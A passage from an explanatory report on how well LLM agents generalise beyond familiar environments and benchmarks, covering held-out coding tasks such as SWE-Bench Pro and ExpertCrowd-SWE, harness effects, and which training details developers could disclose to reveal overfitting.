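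Reinforcement learning can bring agents close to a perfect score in the unseen rooms. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 131 of the 134 games (97.8%). All three failures were in the task type that requires moving two objects. Familiarity with particular rooms could therefore raise this agent's score by at most about 2 points.

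Other agents do perform worse in new rooms. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares an agent trained with GiGPO, a common reinforcement learning method, with one trained to explore more productively. The second agent did about as well in new rooms as in familiar ones, but the GiGPO agent did noticeably worse. The gap between the two agents was about 12 points in new rooms, roughly double the gap in familiar rooms, so a test only in familiar rooms would have greatly understated it.

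A larger change of environment removes nearly all the benefit. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each in one of five text environments, and tested every copy in all five.

| Training environment | Gain in that environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
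| SearchQA (questions answered with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (a crafting game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (a grid world) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained 41 points in the training environment and 3 elsewhere. The gains inside an environment extended to tasks unlike the practised ones. After training only on WebShop's easier tasks, the model improved by 60 points on the harder ones.

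Xi and colleagues changed the commands, the text the agent reads, the background knowledge and the goals all at once, so the table can't show which changes mattered. Much of the gain in ALFWorld probably came from learning which commands the game accepts. The experiment is like moving a coding agent to a new repository, task family and harness at the same time.

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) comes closer to separating tasks from environments. It moved task templates from AndroidWorld to other apps of the same kind and added new templates. AndroidWorld is a phone-use benchmark on which developers had tuned several of the agents. The table gives average scores for 13 agents.

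| Task templates | Original apps | New apps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AndroidWorld | 46.0% | 32.7% | −13.3 |
| Newly written | 45.2% | 31.4% | −13.8 |

Changing the apps lowered scores by 13 to 14 points, while changing the templates lowered them by about 1. But nobody trained matched agents with and without the original apps, so the larger drop may be due to the new apps being harder to use. The new templates could also be easier than the old ones, which would hide a benefit from having practised the old ones. Only some of the 13 agents had been tuned on AndroidWorld, so averaging over all of them shrinks any effect of that tuning.

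### Coding benchmarks with held-out code

*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) has 1,865 tasks in three sets. The 731 public tasks come from open-source repositories. It keeps another 858 held-out tasks private to test for overfitting later. These resemble the public tasks but come from different repositories. The remaining 276 are commercial tasks from startups' private code.

Both private sets would use the same harness as the public set, but they would measure different things. The held-out code is much like the public code, so an agent that does better on the public set has probably benefited from the published tasks or from practice in their repositories. The commercial code should also be absent from pretraining data, so a drop there could reflect the agent's unfamiliarity with the code, but it could equally reflect different kinds of software or harder bugs. At scores near 50%, a tester could reliably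 detect a gap from the public set of at least about 7 points for the held-out tasks and 10 for the commercial ones, before any allowance for clustering.

ExpertCrowd-SWE deals with copied tasks more thoroughly. Engineers wrote 100 new changes for 87 open-source projects and never published their solutions. Vrdoljak and colleagues compared the tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates, though a minority involve the same component as a public task. They released 24 tasks and kept 76 private.

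Other kinds of familiarity remain. Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that the repositories are public and that models have probably trained on their code, but using 87 projects limits how much practice in any one of them could raise the score. The researchers also gave each model the tools its developer normally provides, so any advantage from training with those tools remains.

On DeepSWE, where every model uses a single shell tool, only 0.9 points separated Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the same four models were spread over 34.8 points, and DeepSeek fell from third place to sixth. The two benchmarks differ in tools, grading and choice of tasks, so overfitting may not be the cause of these changes. ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit and uses tasks chosen because current models did poorly on them.

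The 24 public tasks could eventually help detect contamination. If a later model does much better on them than on the private tasks, it has probably trained on them. This test isn't sensitive, though. Judging by the spread of Claude Opus 5.5's scores across tasks, the gap would have to be about 16 points for an 80% chance of detection.

SWE-bench-Live, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of newer issues, can be used to compare SWE-bench's repositories with others in the same harness. SchrodingerRepo keeps the tasks but disguises the code.

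### Sharing the environment on purpose

GDPevo's training and test tasks share a business environment, but no task appears in both sets, so a gain from training can't come from repeating answers. The benchmark uses invented company rules that an agent couldn't know beforehand, such as which customers take priority and which are blacklisted. It spreads these rules across five training tasks and combines them in new ways in five test tasks.

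The agents in *GDPevo* write what they learn into a text file, while the model's weights stay fixed. Every agent improved, by 2.6 to 16.4 points depending on the agent and the feedback it received. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the most, from 50.6% to 67.1%. A model that received all the rules in advance reached 91.6%, so the agents had learned only part of what could be learned from the environment.

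The size of these gains depends partly on how the makers selected the tasks. They kept a group of tasks only if a trial agent improved by about 10 to 30 points after seeing the training tasks, so the results are better suited to comparing agents than to estimating how much a shared environment usually helps.

GDPevo also tested what happens when the environment changes. Agents learned from tasks in customer management, business planning or finance and then attempted tasks in all three fields. When they had learned from correct answers, five of the six moves to another field lowered the score, by up to 5.0 points. When they had learned from the scores of their own attempts, three of the six raised it, by up to 6.5 points. Each field had one group of five test tasks, so any single figure could be due to chance.

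### One model in two harnesses

Arjmandi's study holds the model and the tasks fixed and changes only the harness. Its 256 tasks come from four private codebases and from programming contests held after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorized the answers or, for the private code, to have seen the repositories. On the 80 tasks in the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in deepagents, a neutral harness (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5). GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's harness than in deepagents (−4.4 to +6.9).

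If developers train their models in their own harnesses, the models would probably score higher there. The study found no such advantage on average, but it could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more, twice the harness effect in the invented example. For Claude, the average also combines a 9.0-point deficit for Anthropic's harness on the 61 repository tasks with a 23.7-point lead on the 19 contest tasks. Arjmandi chose to split the tasks this way after seeing the data and treats the result as a pattern for others to test.

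The outcome also depends on a scoring decision. Attempts stopped after 20 minutes, and the grader then tested whatever patch existed. Claude ran out of time in only one attempt in Anthropic's harness but in 32 of 160 in the neutral harness, and 11 of those 32 patches passed. If Arjmandi had counted all 32 as failures, as the original plan specified, Anthropic's harness would have been about 5.6 points ahead.

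Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that training caused it, because one harness may be better for every model. It would help to run both models in both companies' harnesses and see whether each does relatively better in its own company's harness. Comparing scores from before and after training would still give the strongest evidence.

### What developers would have to disclose

Outsiders can run few of these comparisons without knowing what an agent practised. Four disclosures would make most of them possible.

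| Disclosure | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|
| Training repositories, with the number of tasks and attempts in each | Score the benchmark's practised and unpractised repositories separately |
| Training harnesses, with their versions and tool definitions | Choose a test harness that is new to the agent |
| Task recipes: where the tasks came from, who or what wrote the issues, and how grading worked | Judge how closely the practice resembled the benchmark |
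| Scores before and after training in a harness kept out of training | Estimate how much of the gain depends on the training harness |

Pu and colleagues come close to measuring the two kinds separately in a second experiment, on software repair. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on SWE-rebench tasks in mini-swe-agent, after removing every task whose repository appears in SWE-bench Verified. The model's score on that benchmark rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. The 16.6-point gain therefore didn't come from practice on tasks from Django or the other 11 projects in the benchmark, though the base model may well have read their code in pretraining.

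The agent practised on GitHub issues in the same harness used for the test, and it received a penalty whenever an attempt ended without a usable patch. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to submit something the grader could test. There is no result from a second harness to check this.

A held-out harness works best if the developer names it before training begins, since otherwise the developer can easily pick whichever harness gives the best result. Developers who consider their list of training repositories a trade secret could still publish separate resolve rates for the benchmark repositories used in training and those that weren't, each measured before and after training.
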